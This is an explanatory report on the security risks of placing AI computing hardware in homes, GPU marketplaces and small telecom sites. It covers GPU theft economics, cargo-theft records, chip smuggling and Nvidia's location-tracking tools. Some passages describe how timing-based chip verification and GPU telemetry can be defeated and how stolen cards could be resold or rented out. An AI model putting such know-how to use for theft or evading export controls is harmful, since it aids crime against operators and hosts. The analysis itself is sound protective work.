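# Security risks of AI hardware placed in homes and other unguarded sites

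## What AI hardware is being placed in homes, and what does a guarded data center add?

Most computers that run large AI models are in data centers, which have fences, guards and locked machine halls. Companies have begun to put the same kind of hardware elsewhere, such as in a cabinet on the side of a house, and have proposed installing it in small telecom buildings. Online marketplaces also let people rent out the graphics cards in their own computers to strangers.

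Hardware at unguarded sites faces risks that a guarded building mostly prevents. A thief may steal the chips. Someone with physical access may tamper with a machine, or copy the AI model and customers' data from it. The person who keeps the machine may cheat the customers whose work runs there, and an intruder may break in over the network or put the computing power to a harmful use. Some of these things have happened, researchers have shown others only in a laboratory, and the rest are inferences from how the hardware works. As of early October 2026, no public report had described a theft from, or a break-in to, a company-owned AI machine at a private home. Very few such machines existed by then, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of low risk.

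### Chips, models and work that fits in a house

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Chip designers made it for video games, but it also suits neural networks, which need the same sort of arithmetic in bulk. GPUs now do most AI computation. "Accelerator" is a broader term that also includes chips that do only AI work.

A trained AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, even without its maker's consent. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

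Training sets a model's weights by running huge amounts of text or images through a computer, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The difference largely determines what can go in a house. According to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips that exchange data in near real time, which still requires one big building. Inference needs far less traffic between chips. Many requests are unrelated, so a company can send each to whichever machine is free or close to the user.

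Inference needs the model's weights on the machine that runs it, along with the user's request in a form the processor can work on. Unless the chip has special protection, both are exposed in the machine's memory while it computes. Inference is the work best suited to homes, but it also brings into them the two things that a model's maker and its customers would most like to keep private.

### Nodes that a company owns and a household hosts

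The most detailed public plan comes from SPAN, a San Francisco company that makes smart electrical panels, which measure and control the power going to each circuit in a home. SPAN (2026) announced XFRA on 13 April, with the chip maker Nvidia and the home builder PulteGroup among its partners. XFRA is a planned network of small, self-contained computing units, or nodes, at houses and small businesses. SPAN plans to sell the network's capacity to cloud and AI companies. SPAN is the operator, the household with the node on its property is the host, and a customer whose work runs on the node is a tenant. A node may have more than one tenant at a time.

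AI hardware is being placed in houses because they already have electrical connections that they seldom use in full. A substation upgrade for a 100-megawatt data center takes four to seven years in most of the United States, Scientific American reports. Chris Lander, SPAN's vice president for XFRA, told the magazine that most newer single-family houses have 200-amp service and peak at about 80 amps. Keeping another 40 amps in reserve leaves about 80, enough for a node, which draws about 12.5 kilowatts at full power, or roughly 52 amps at 240 volts. Around 8,000 nodes would match the draw of a 100-megawatt data center. In Latitude Media's *Span to launch mini AI data centers for distributed at home compute*, SPAN's founder and chief executive, Arch Rao, estimated that a deployment across 8,000 new homes would take roughly six months and cost $3 million per megawatt, compared with three to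 five years and upwards of $15 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt data center.

pv magazine's *Span and Nvidia to develop AI data centers in your backyard* (2026), drawing on a video by Rao, lists the hardware in the home unit as Dell PowerEdge servers with 16 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, four AMD EPYC processors and 3 terabytes of memory, connected to a 24-port gigabit network switch. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that this was "pretty beefy" and that a modest-size large language model could run on it. The unit is about the size of an air conditioner and would go on a wall in the side yard, near the existing electrical equipment.

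*XFRA White Paper* (Rao and Lander, 2026) describes a node with two compute modules of eight GPUs each, liquid cooling, a heat pump, a local management gateway and a battery that can also back up the house. Central software, the XFRA Secure Orchestration Layer (XSOL), assigns jobs to nodes and moves them elsewhere when the power fails or the utility asks for less load. XSOL is thus the fleet manager, the one piece of software that controls every node. Besides inference, the paper proposes using the nodes for cloud gaming, rendering and simulation. It leaves the largest training runs to big data centers but allows for some fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often on a customer's own data. A node might then hold whole private data sets as well as the requests passing through it.

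Little of this exists so far. In April SPAN had in-house prototypes that served paying customers, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Startups are installing tiny data centers in people's homes*, reported prototype nodes in Northern California in May. The next step is a pilot in 100 newly built houses in the Southwest, probably in Nevada or Arizona, with a total of 1,600 GPUs and about 1.25 megawatts. Reports of its start date have shifted. Rao and Lander expected it early in the third quarter of 2026, and Scientific American expected it in the fall. CBS News' *As massive data centers face opposition*, which was online at the start of September, reported that SPAN was still testing in a limited number of Californian homes and that the 100-home pilot would come "later this year". No report of a start had appeared by early October, though SPAN may have begun without announcing it.

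SPAN aims to add more than a gigawatt a year from 2027, though it has not yet reported reaching its first hundred houses. If all of that capacity came from home-size nodes, it would be about 80,000 nodes and 1.28 million GPUs a year. The number of sites would be smaller, because SPAN also plans a larger commercial node for businesses and office buildings.

SPAN's statements about money are not quite consistent. They bear on who owns the box, which matters because an owner is allowed to open it and a household that only hosts it may not be. Rao told Latitude Media that SPAN will own the computing hardware and the battery, much as a third party may own the solar panels on a roof, and that the household will pay $150 a month for energy and internet together. According to the white paper, installation costs the homeowner nothing, and the household receives a monthly rental payment that covers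 part of its bills. SPAN's help page, *What is XFRA*, tells buyers of new homes that the price of the house will reflect the price of XFRA and that the details are still in development. The simplest reading is that SPAN keeps the computers whatever the household pays for the rest, but that is a guess.

Sunrun, a residential solar company, is also piloting AI compute nodes in homes. The nodes are about the size of a small desktop computer and go into homes that already have Sunrun's solar panels and batteries, Utility Dive reported in July 2026. The company counts more than 1.1 million solar and battery customers, but that total includes homes with panels and no battery. It pays hosts an unspecified amount and sells the computing capacity to enterprises, according to Electrek's *Sunrun wants to pay you*. TechInformed's *Sunrun tests in home AI compute as data centers strain the grid* reported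 that the announcement gave no node count, hardware specifications or detailed security architecture, though Sunrun listed data security and cybersecurity among the risks in its forward-looking statement. A desktop-size node would be easier to carry away than XFRA's cabinet, but it presumably holds far less of value to a thief.

The British startup heata runs an older, related scheme. It installs servers in people's homes, where they process cloud workloads and their waste heat warms the hot water cylinder. Rogelberg puts the number at about 100 homes. She mentions processors and cloud computing but not AI chips, so heata is a precedent for running other people's work on a company's server in a stranger's house, more than for the use of AI hardware. The server has to be indoors to heat the cylinder, which keeps it away from people in the street but puts it closer to the family.

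### GPUs that the host owns and rents out

On a GPU marketplace, the host buys the hardware, installs the marketplace's software and offers the machine for rent. A tenant picks an offer or lets the service pick one, sends a packaged program with its data, and pays for the time. The marketplace takes a share of the payment.

Vast.ai lists machines that range from single computers in private homes to racks in professional data centers. Salad pays owners of gaming PCs for the use of their machines when they are not playing. io.net pools GPUs from many suppliers and uses a cryptocurrency token for payment. These services differ a good deal in how they screen hosts and in how much a tenant can find out about the machine. But in all of them, a tenant's work may run on a computer whose owner bought it, set it up and can open it at any time without violating a rule or breaking a seal. The owner normally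 also has administrator rights, and so controls the operating system that the tenant's program runs on.

For an operator like SPAN, a host who opens the cabinet is an intruder. On a marketplace the same person is doing maintenance.

### Small commercial sites

Small buildings that hold equipment and few people fall between homes and large data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants to repurpose over 130 old telco buildings*, relaying a report by The Information, describes talks between Nvidia and the American internet provider Brightspeed. Brightspeed has about 130 buildings, many of which already handle data and voice traffic and have the power supply to do so. Nvidia reportedly estimates that the buildings could together supply around 1 gigawatt, enough for more than 2,200 racks of its Vera Rubin generation, each with 72 GPUs. The buildings would still need cooling and permits, and it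 is unclear who would own the chips.

On average, that is about 17 racks and 1,200 GPUs per building. A burglar who got into one would find about 75 times as many GPUs as in an XFRA node, but they would be in heavy racks behind a solid wall. It is unclear from the report whether the buildings have staff. Telecom sites like these are often unstaffed, and the security case would be quite different if these are too.

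Other companies besides Nvidia have had this idea. The Spanish operator Telefónica has turned old copper telephone exchanges into 17 mini data centers, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica completes nationwide rollout of 17 edge nodes in Spain*. It is again unclear whether these sites contain GPUs or have guards.

### What SPAN has said about security

SPAN has published more about how it plans to protect its hardware than any other company that wants to put AI hardware on other people's property, but the plans take up only two short paragraphs of the white paper.

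Rao and Lander write that XSOL enforces encrypted communications, strong identity and access controls, and enough isolation between workloads for several tenants to share a node. Monitoring and audit logs across the fleet are meant to show whether the security holds up. For the hardware, they list secure enclosures, monitoring and tamper-evident protections, meaning seals or similar devices that show if someone has opened the box. If somebody removes or compromises a device, SPAN can revoke its credentials to cut it off from workloads and sensitive data. The diagram of a node also includes a security camera, which they do not discuss in the text. In the chapter on risks, they ask whether the company can consistently deliver security, performance and uptime across a distributed fleet.

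These measures are sensible, and most of them would suit any cloud service. The physical protections are weaker. A tamper-evident seal can show a later inspector that someone opened the device, but it does not stop the intruder or erase anything. Erasing the secrets inside requires a tamper-responding device, which destroys them when it is opened. Revoking credentials keeps a stolen node from fetching new work, but it does not by itself protect the weights and data already on the node. It also happens only after someone at SPAN notices the theft.

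Rao and Lander do not mention encryption of stored data, confidential computing, or attestation. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data from the machine's own administrator while the processor works on it. Attestation is a signed report from a chip about the hardware and software running there, which a customer can check remotely. SPAN may well use some of these. On its help page, the company declines to share further technical details during the proof of concept, and a first-edition marketing document would not normally contain a full security design. But a tenant relying only on the public statements would have no reason to count on any of these protections.

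### What the guarded building adds

Fences, guards, cameras and identity checks limit how many people get near the machines in a large data center, and the operator knows who those people are. *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (last updated in May 2024) lists six layers of physical controls at Google's own sites. It then discusses someone who has legitimately passed all six and is within arm's length of a rack. Google calls the gap between that person and the software on the machine the physical-to-logical space. The company compares the machine to a mobile phone, which people hand over only for a good reason, even when it is locked.

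Google covers this gap partly by limiting what an intruder can access. Its engineers remove or disable exposed ports and lock the remaining ones in firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. They encrypt stored data and, where the hardware allows, use attestation to keep unauthorized devices out of service. Some racks also have a locked enclosure with an alarm. Sensors and small built-in management computers report logins, newly inserted devices and opened cases in real time. When these signals together indicate a serious threat, such as a rack-door alarm and an opened chassis, programs automatically shut down and wipe sensitive data, the network isolates the rack, and the work moves to other machines. Google concludes that an intruder who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". This strong claim rests on the company's word, but the design is clear enough to use as a standard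 for comparison.

A node on a house wall lacks the outer layers of a data center's security. It has no guard, and if there is a fence, it wasn't built to protect the node. The household, rather than the operator, controls who can get near the node, and it admits guests, plumbers and eventually the next owner of the house. Google plans for an insider on the data center floor as a threat scenario. At a house, the insider is a resident who can work on the node all night with no colleague watching.

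An operator can also use the inner layers of data center security at a home, by disabling ports, encrypting disks, checking attestations or fitting a switch that wipes the memory when the cabinet opens. SPAN already promises the enclosure and the monitoring. But a home has no guards to respond to an alarm. In a data center a guard arrives within minutes, while an alarm from a side yard in Nevada alerts a control room, which may call the police. SPAN would need 8,000 such yards to replace one large data center and cannot staff them, so the automatic defenses would have to work without the guards who back them up at Google.

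Houses have some protection. Residents notice strangers, and a node with 16 GPUs is a much less valuable target than a hall with thousands. Rao and Lander argue that a distributed fleet has far fewer single points of failure. That is right for outages, but distribution is less helpful for protecting secrets, because if the same model runs on every node, a thief needs to breach only the least protected one.

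A telecom building falls somewhere between a home and a guarded data center in physical security. It has solid walls and a locked door, but nobody lives there, so if it has no staff at night, nobody is there to see a break-in.

### Who has to trust whom

In a guarded data center, the operator usually controls both the machines and the site and keeps the public out, so a customer effectively has to trust only one company. Moving the hardware elsewhere splits that company's role among several parties, some of whom don't know about each other. The table lists what each party relies on before any technical protection is added. The model owner is whoever holds the rights to the weights and wants them kept secret, so that row doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download. The company running a marketplace owns no nodes, so it fits the operator's role only loosely.

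| Party | Operator's node at a home (XFRA, Sunrun, heata) | Host's own GPU on a marketplace (Vast.ai, Salad, io.net) | Small commercial site (Brightspeed proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Trusts the operator to guard the weights, and through it every host whose node holds a copy | Trusts each host who receives a copy, usually a stranger with full control of the machine | Trusts the operator and everyone with a key to the building |
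| Tenant | Trusts the operator to keep other tenants out of its data, and the host not to open the node | Trusts the host to leave its data alone, and to do the work on the hardware it paid for | Trusts the operator, and the building's owner if that is another company |
| Operator | Trusts the host not to open, move or unplug the node, and tenants not to attack the fleet or misuse it | The marketplace trusts hosts to describe their machines truthfully, and tenants not to misuse them | Trusts the building's owner, visiting technicians and its tenants |
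| Host | Trusts the operator with a powerful networked machine at the house, and with the choice of tenants | Trusts unknown tenants to run their programs on the host's own computer, and the marketplace to pay | The building's owner trusts the operator with power, cooling and network links beside its own equipment |
| Passer-by | Nobody has screened this person, who can walk up to an outdoor cabinet; the operator relies on the enclosure and on the household's attention | Has to break into the home first; the host relies on ordinary locks | Can reach the outer door; the operator relies on walls, locks and a remote alarm |

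## How likely is theft of the GPUs, and can stolen ones be traced or disabled?

The most valuable parts of an XFRA node are its 16 GPUs. TechRadar's *This US start-up wants to pay you to host a data center* put their price at around $10,000 each in the spring of 2026. At that price, the GPUs would be worth $160,000 on the wall of one house, $16 million in the 100-home pilot and about $1.3 billion across 8,000 nodes. The price is a round figure and may have changed since.

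The processors and memory in a node are also worth stealing, so the price of the GPUs alone understates the value of what a thief could take. Arch Rao's estimate of $3 million per megawatt presumably covers the installation but not the computers, because it comes to $37,500 for a 12.5-kilowatt node, less than a quarter of the price of the GPUs.

### The theft record so far

Nobody has published a theft rate for AI hardware in private houses. In *Residential AI Data Centers*, Saquella (2026) warns that organized thieves already target GPUs and that houses are not built to protect such equipment. He ran security operations and investigations at Cox Communications for years, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he gives no figures. BGR's *This Tech Startup Wants To Put A Mini Nvidia Data Center* reports similar worries from people online, but these are evidence of little beyond public unease.

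Thefts from trucks are better documented. CargoNet, a service of the data company Verisk, collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. Verisk estimated 2025 losses at $725 million. The average theft that year was worth $273,990, up 36% from the year before, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Thieves are now taking fewer but more valuable loads. Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров* reports that CargoNet counted 677 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, down 26%, while losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, an average of about $450,000 per incident.

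AI hardware accounts for part of this. Overhaul, a freight risk management company, estimates lost AI cargo in 2026 at more than $150 million, according to Finance.ua. NBC News counted over $100 million of data center equipment stolen in transit since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes two of the cases, and Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* describes a recovery in Illinois.

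| When and where | Load | Value | Outcome reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Reno, Nevada | Semiconductors and Apple products | $15 million | None | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026, Reno, Nevada | Data center equipment | $38 million | None | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026, Mojave Desert area | Server equipment bound for Georgia | $13 million | Trailer vanished after a car hit its escort | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
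| June 2026, California | Server rack components bound for Texas | $10 million | Trailer vanished in the same way, with false tracking data | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
| June 2026, Chicago area | Copper wire from Alabama and power equipment from Florida | $1.3 million | Sheriff's investigators recovered both trailers | Kundu, IBTimes UK |

TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) had reported staged crashes in August, involving loads moving from Silicon Valley to Southern California. These may be the same two cases, since investigator Gerardo Pachuca is the source for both accounts.

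It is less clear how many GPUs were in these loads. According to Tom's Hardware, NBC did not mention GPUs by name, but servers bound for AI data centers probably held some. Techstrong.it describes a stolen trailer with 40 server racks and more than 100,000 memory modules, together worth about $31 million. Overhaul puts a flagship AI rack at about $3 million. Forty of those would cost $120 million, so the stolen racks must have been cheaper ones. The clearest GPU theft in these accounts is the 2021 hijacking of a shipment of EVGA graphics cards in Southern California, which Kundu mentions.

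### From trucks to houses

The $13 million trailer was worth as much as the GPUs in 81 nodes, so a gang that can steal a trailer in one night has little reason to burgle 81 houses. The more likely thieves of a home node are local burglars, or people who know the site from installing or servicing the equipment.

But a trailer is harder to rob in some ways. Off-duty police officers helped escort the Georgia load. Thieves find valuable shipments by breaking into freight brokers' online accounts and reading the cargo lists. A burglar wouldn't need to do this for an XFRA node, because news reports have described its contents and the cabinet is mounted outdoors.

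The closest parallel in the freight data is theft from unattended trailers. *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft*, an article in The Trucker on CargoNet's figures for the third quarter of 2025, lists enterprise computer hardware among the thieves' main targets. Some groups had switched from elaborate fraud to the simpler theft of unattended loaded trailers, especially in Southern California, the Bay Area, Phoenix and Lake Tahoe. SPAN's pilot will probably be in Nevada or Arizona. This suggests that buyers for such goods and thieves who can reach them are already in the region, though it doesn't prove that the same people would steal a wall-mounted box.

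Home nodes also travel by truck, and the GPUs for the whole pilot would fit in one or two trailers. Nodes may then wait in a warehouse or on the walls of new houses that nobody has moved into yet. An operator could easily lose more from one stolen shipment than from years of thefts from occupied homes.

Outdoor air conditioners, charging cables and telecom batteries would make a better comparison, since they also stand unguarded and thieves strip them for metal or cells. But calculating a theft rate requires the number of units installed as well as the number stolen, and crime statistics seldom include the number installed. Even cargo theft has no national category in the United States, as Techstrong.it notes, so police may file it as vehicle theft or property crime. The rate for air conditioners would also probably underestimate the rate for nodes once thieves learned that a node holds $160,000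 of GPUs, which are worth far more than the copper in an air conditioner.

### What theft would cost an operator

The table shows the expected yearly loss per node at several assumed theft rates, because no measured rate is available. The expected loss is the chance of a theft in a year multiplied by the value taken, assuming that the thief takes all 16 GPUs and that none are recovered.

| Yearly theft rate | Expected loss per node | Thefts a year among 8,000 nodes | Loss across 8,000 nodes |
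|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $160 | 8 | $1.28 million |
| 1% | $1,600 | 80 | $12.8 million |
| 5% | $8,000 | 400 | $64 million |

SPAN has not said what a node earns. Slides on GPU security from the SoCal Linux Expo (2026) list rates of $5 to $12 per GPU-hour, along with a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the H100, a more expensive Nvidia data center GPU. Even $5 is surely far too high for a $10,000 GPU, so a more careful guess uses a quarter of that rate, $1.25, to reflect the cheaper hardware. A node's sixteen GPUs have 140,160 hours to sell in a year. If customers use half of them, the node brings in about $88,000 a year, compared with about $700,000 if SPAN sold every hour at $5.

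Theft at 0.1% a year would take a trivial share of that revenue. At 1% it would take about 2%, and at 5% it would take 9%, before SPAN had paid for electricity, internet access, the household's share or the GPUs themselves. Theft can also be compared with depreciation, which doesn't require assuming a rental price. If a GPU lasts five years, the node loses $32,000 of value a year through age. Theft at 1% would add a twentieth to that loss, and theft at 5% would add a quarter.

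Theft of hardware alone would probably not make the business fail unless it became common. These calculations leave out repairs, lost rental income, damage to the house, and whatever the thief could do with the models and data on the disks. They also use a constant theft rate, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The nodes are alike, and a builder may put dozens of them on one street. A thief who learns to open one quickly could do the same to the rest, and a first successful sale would encourage more thefts. A fleet could therefore have almost no thefts for two years and then many in a short time.

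### Why no single house justifies a guard

Spreading the hardware out limits the damage from any one theft. A burglar at one house can take at most $160,000 of GPUs from a fleet worth $1.3 billion, or about one part in 8,000.

Human guards would cost too much for a single node. At an assumed $20 an hour per guard, staffing one post around the clock costs about $175,000 a year, more than all the GPUs in the node. In a data center with 128,000 of the same GPUs, ten such posts would cost about 0.14% of the value of the chips each year. If an operator cares only about the hardware and has a 1% annual theft rate, it shouldn't spend more than about $1,600 a year per node on preventing theft. That may pay for a good lock and an alarm.

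A guard is easier to justify at a telecom building than at a house. Brightspeed's sites would hold an average of about 17 racks each, worth around $51 million at Overhaul's figure of $3 million for a flagship rack. A guard post would cost about a third of one percent of that. An operator that left such a building unstaffed at night would be choosing to save money, whereas it has no sensible alternative to leaving a house unstaffed.

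Hosts on a GPU marketplace have the least to lose, but they own the hardware and bear any loss themselves. Someone who rents out one graphics card from a bedroom faces the ordinary risk of burglary, because a burglar outside can't tell that the card is there. If it is stolen, home insurance may not cover it, because it was being used to earn money. Saquella advises households that host nodes to ask for separate insurance too, even though SPAN would apparently own the computers.

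### Who would buy a stolen GPU

A thief gets much less than the list price, and how much less depends on the buyer. *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists* (Morales, 2026) suggests that equipment like that in the Illinois loads is hard to sell because it is specialized. TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves* adds that manufacturers stamp serial numbers on their products, and that buyers who spend millions usually want paperwork and proof of ownership.

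These obstacles are weaker for the GPUs in a home node. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 as a plug-in card that fits an ordinary workstation, and the buyer of a single card is less likely to ask for documents than a company filling a data center. SPAN cools its GPUs with liquid, so a buyer might have to fit a different cooler, which would be inconvenient but feasible. A thief might not even need a buyer, because he could put the cards in a PC and rent them out on a GPU marketplace, unless the marketplace compared serial numbers with a list of stolen ones. At the guessed rate of $1.25 an hour for half the year, each card would bring in about $5,500 before electricity. No public case of this is known, but these marketplaces exist so that people can rent hardware from strangers.

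Export controls could make stolen GPUs more valuable. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. She reports that the company has stopped selling even the H200, the most advanced chip it had a license to ship there. The GPUs in an XFRA node are from the newer Blackwell generation. When legal supply is short and demand is strong, buyers pay a premium, and smugglers can pass some of it on to thieves.

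Suppose, for illustration, that a local fence pays 30% of list price for a card without papers. The thief gets $3,000 a card, or $48,000 for the node. If a smuggler can sell the same card for $15,000 in a country without legal supply, he can pay the thief $6,000 and still have $9,000 for transport, bribes and profit. That doubles the thief's take to $96,000. Nobody in that chain would ask for paperwork either, because they all already deal in goods with false papers or none.

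AI chips do seem to be smuggled on a large scale. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, and that a November 2025 indictment concerned chips sent through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Both were accusations at that stage. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

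Home nodes look like a poor source of GPUs, because a network would have to rob 625 houses to collect $100 million of them at list price. Buying is easier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, was a major customer of Nvidia. An organization that can order chips openly through a company like that does not need to steal them. Smaller brokers might, particularly if tighter rules closed off the purchases.

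It is plausible but unproven that stolen chips already reach countries under US export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that law enforcement officials believe entities in those countries, including China, buy equipment stolen from trucks, and that thieves often have an overseas buyer before they strike. Scott Cornell of TAPA Americas, an industry association against cargo theft, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen loads of all kinds leave the US. Verified Carrier, which vets trucking companies, has seen suspicious activity linked to US cargo theft in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova, but the fraudsters could just as well be based in those countries as be sending the goods there. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established where any individual stolen shipment went.

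### What happens when SPAN revokes a node's credentials

SPAN responds to theft by revoking the node's credentials. These are presumably a secret key that the fleet manager checks before it sends a job or unlocks data, so a thief can't plug the node in elsewhere and keep receiving jobs from SPAN.

Revocation doesn't affect the GPUs themselves, which work without SPAN's authorization. A thief can move the cards to another computer, install Nvidia's ordinary drivers, and use or sell them.

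A stronger measure would be a lock like the one on modern smartphones, which can refuse to work after a reset until the previous owner signs in. The maker's servers enforce the lock. A locked phone still has some value as parts, but much less than a working one. Nvidia offers nothing comparable for its GPUs. When it announced fleet-tracking software in December 2025, it told CNBC that "there is no kill switch" and that neither the company nor outsiders could use the software to disable a chip (report reposted by Vietnam Star).

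Nvidia has good reasons to refuse to build a universal off switch. Anyone who stole the codes, or forced Nvidia to hand them over, could shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with the smugglers'. Foreign customers would also worry that the US government might order their data centers shut down. A lock that only the chip's owner could set would avoid some of these problems, but it would need hardware that a thief couldn't reset, and attackers would try to break that hardware. The tradeoff may be different for an operator of GPUs in homes, which would gain more from a lock than the owner of a guarded data center because anyone can reach its GPUs.

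### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Even if nobody can disable a stolen GPU, a GPS tracker might help the owner find it. In Illinois, investigators found the trailer of copper wire because a tracker inside kept transmitting from a truck yard, even though the thieves had changed the license plate. In the theft of the Texas-bound load, however, the tracking application received false coordinates, so it didn't help. A tracker in a node's cabinet also fails if the thief takes the GPUs and leaves the cabinet behind.

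Location verification tries to tie the evidence to the chip itself. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware and sends the result back. The server measures the time in between. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × reply time) ÷ 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server puts an upper limit on the distance between them. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Phoenix gets a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 kilometers out and back, and the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. Light in optical fiber moves at about two thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to 500 kilometers, but a cautious verifier uses the higher speed in case someone has a faster radio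 link. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 11,000 kilometers from Phoenix, could not reply in less than 73 milliseconds. With servers in several cities, the verifier can draw a circle around each one at its distance limit, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

A cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so he can make the chip look further from the server than it is but not closer. This suits export control, because a smuggler who wants a chip in China to pass as one in Malaysia would have to make it look closer to a server there. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a small computer near the server could then sign the replies while the chip ran on another continent.

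Location verification based on reply times is much less useful for finding a stolen node across town. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through fiber and back. A home internet connection can easily add several milliseconds, and that delay varies from moment to moment. Police looking for a street address would get further with the stolen machine's IP address, if the thief was careless enough to connect it to the internet with its old software still installed.

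### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built software that indicates which country a chip is operating in, Wccftech reported, citing a company statement. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025) describes the software as an optional service for monitoring the temperature, power use and performance of a fleet of GPUs. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* noted that Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to manage fleets, while lawmakers were pressing for measures against smuggling.

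The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (Nvidia, 2026) says the service also uses attestation to check the GPUs' integrity. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the service combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

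On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia said this would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also plans physical inspections after delivery (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, but 8,000 home nodes would hold more. Nvidia has not disclosed a start date for the requirement or any penalties for ignoring it.

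An American operator of home nodes falls outside this rule but could presumably choose to install the software, if it supports the operator's GPUs. The benefit against theft would be modest, because the agent runs on the server and a thief who moves the cards to another machine has no reason to install it there. The operator would see that 16 GPUs had stopped reporting, but its own monitoring would show that anyway.

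A chip's maker cannot monitor it after it leaves the factory, and whoever controls the computer also controls much of what it reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

Monfared and colleagues try a way to check what a GPU is doing without trusted hardware at its end. A remote party sends the GPU puzzles that take a known amount of work, such as large matrix multiplications or a long chain of steps that must be done in order, and times the answers. Slow answers suggest that the GPU is busy with something else, or that a different machine is doing the work. Monfared and colleagues offer these timings only as rough signs of use, and did not design them to show where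 a GPU is. The method also requires the GPU to answer, so a thief with cards in his garage can ignore the puzzles, though smugglers who run a data center under inspection may have to respond.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking by law. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. It would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires chip tracking from its own customers.

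The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to be included in the final text. As of 4 December it was not yet law because Congress had not passed the defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so it will probably pass this one.

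The bill's main requirement would do little directly for a household in Nevada, because it covers chips that leave the country. A GPU sold to an American operator wouldn't need a tracking mechanism, and would almost certainly still lack one if it were stolen and smuggled abroad. Nvidia might include the feature in domestic chips anyway if building one version for every market were simpler. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer, which could eventually include a lock like the ones on phones.

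Despite its name, a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, targets illegal exports rather than theft. The Senate passed it in May 2026. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from export violations they help expose. Someone who reported a neighbor for stealing a wall-mounted node would receive nothing unless the GPUs had also been sent abroad.

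## What would an intruder gain by copying the model weights or the data?

A burglar who takes every GPU from an XFRA node gets hardware with a list price of $160,000, and the operator soon notices that the node is offline. Someone who copies the model on the node can leave everything in place, so the operator may never find out, and it can't get the copy back. The copy could be worth nothing, or it could be of a model that cost more than $100 million to train.

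### Where the weights are on a running node

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the GPUs pass the text so far through a stack of layers, and in each layer they multiply it by large tables of weights. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but which weights they use changes from token to token, so the machine still needs all of them available.

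The GPUs also need the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they require changes to the model, and *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes them as needing a lot of computation or communication.

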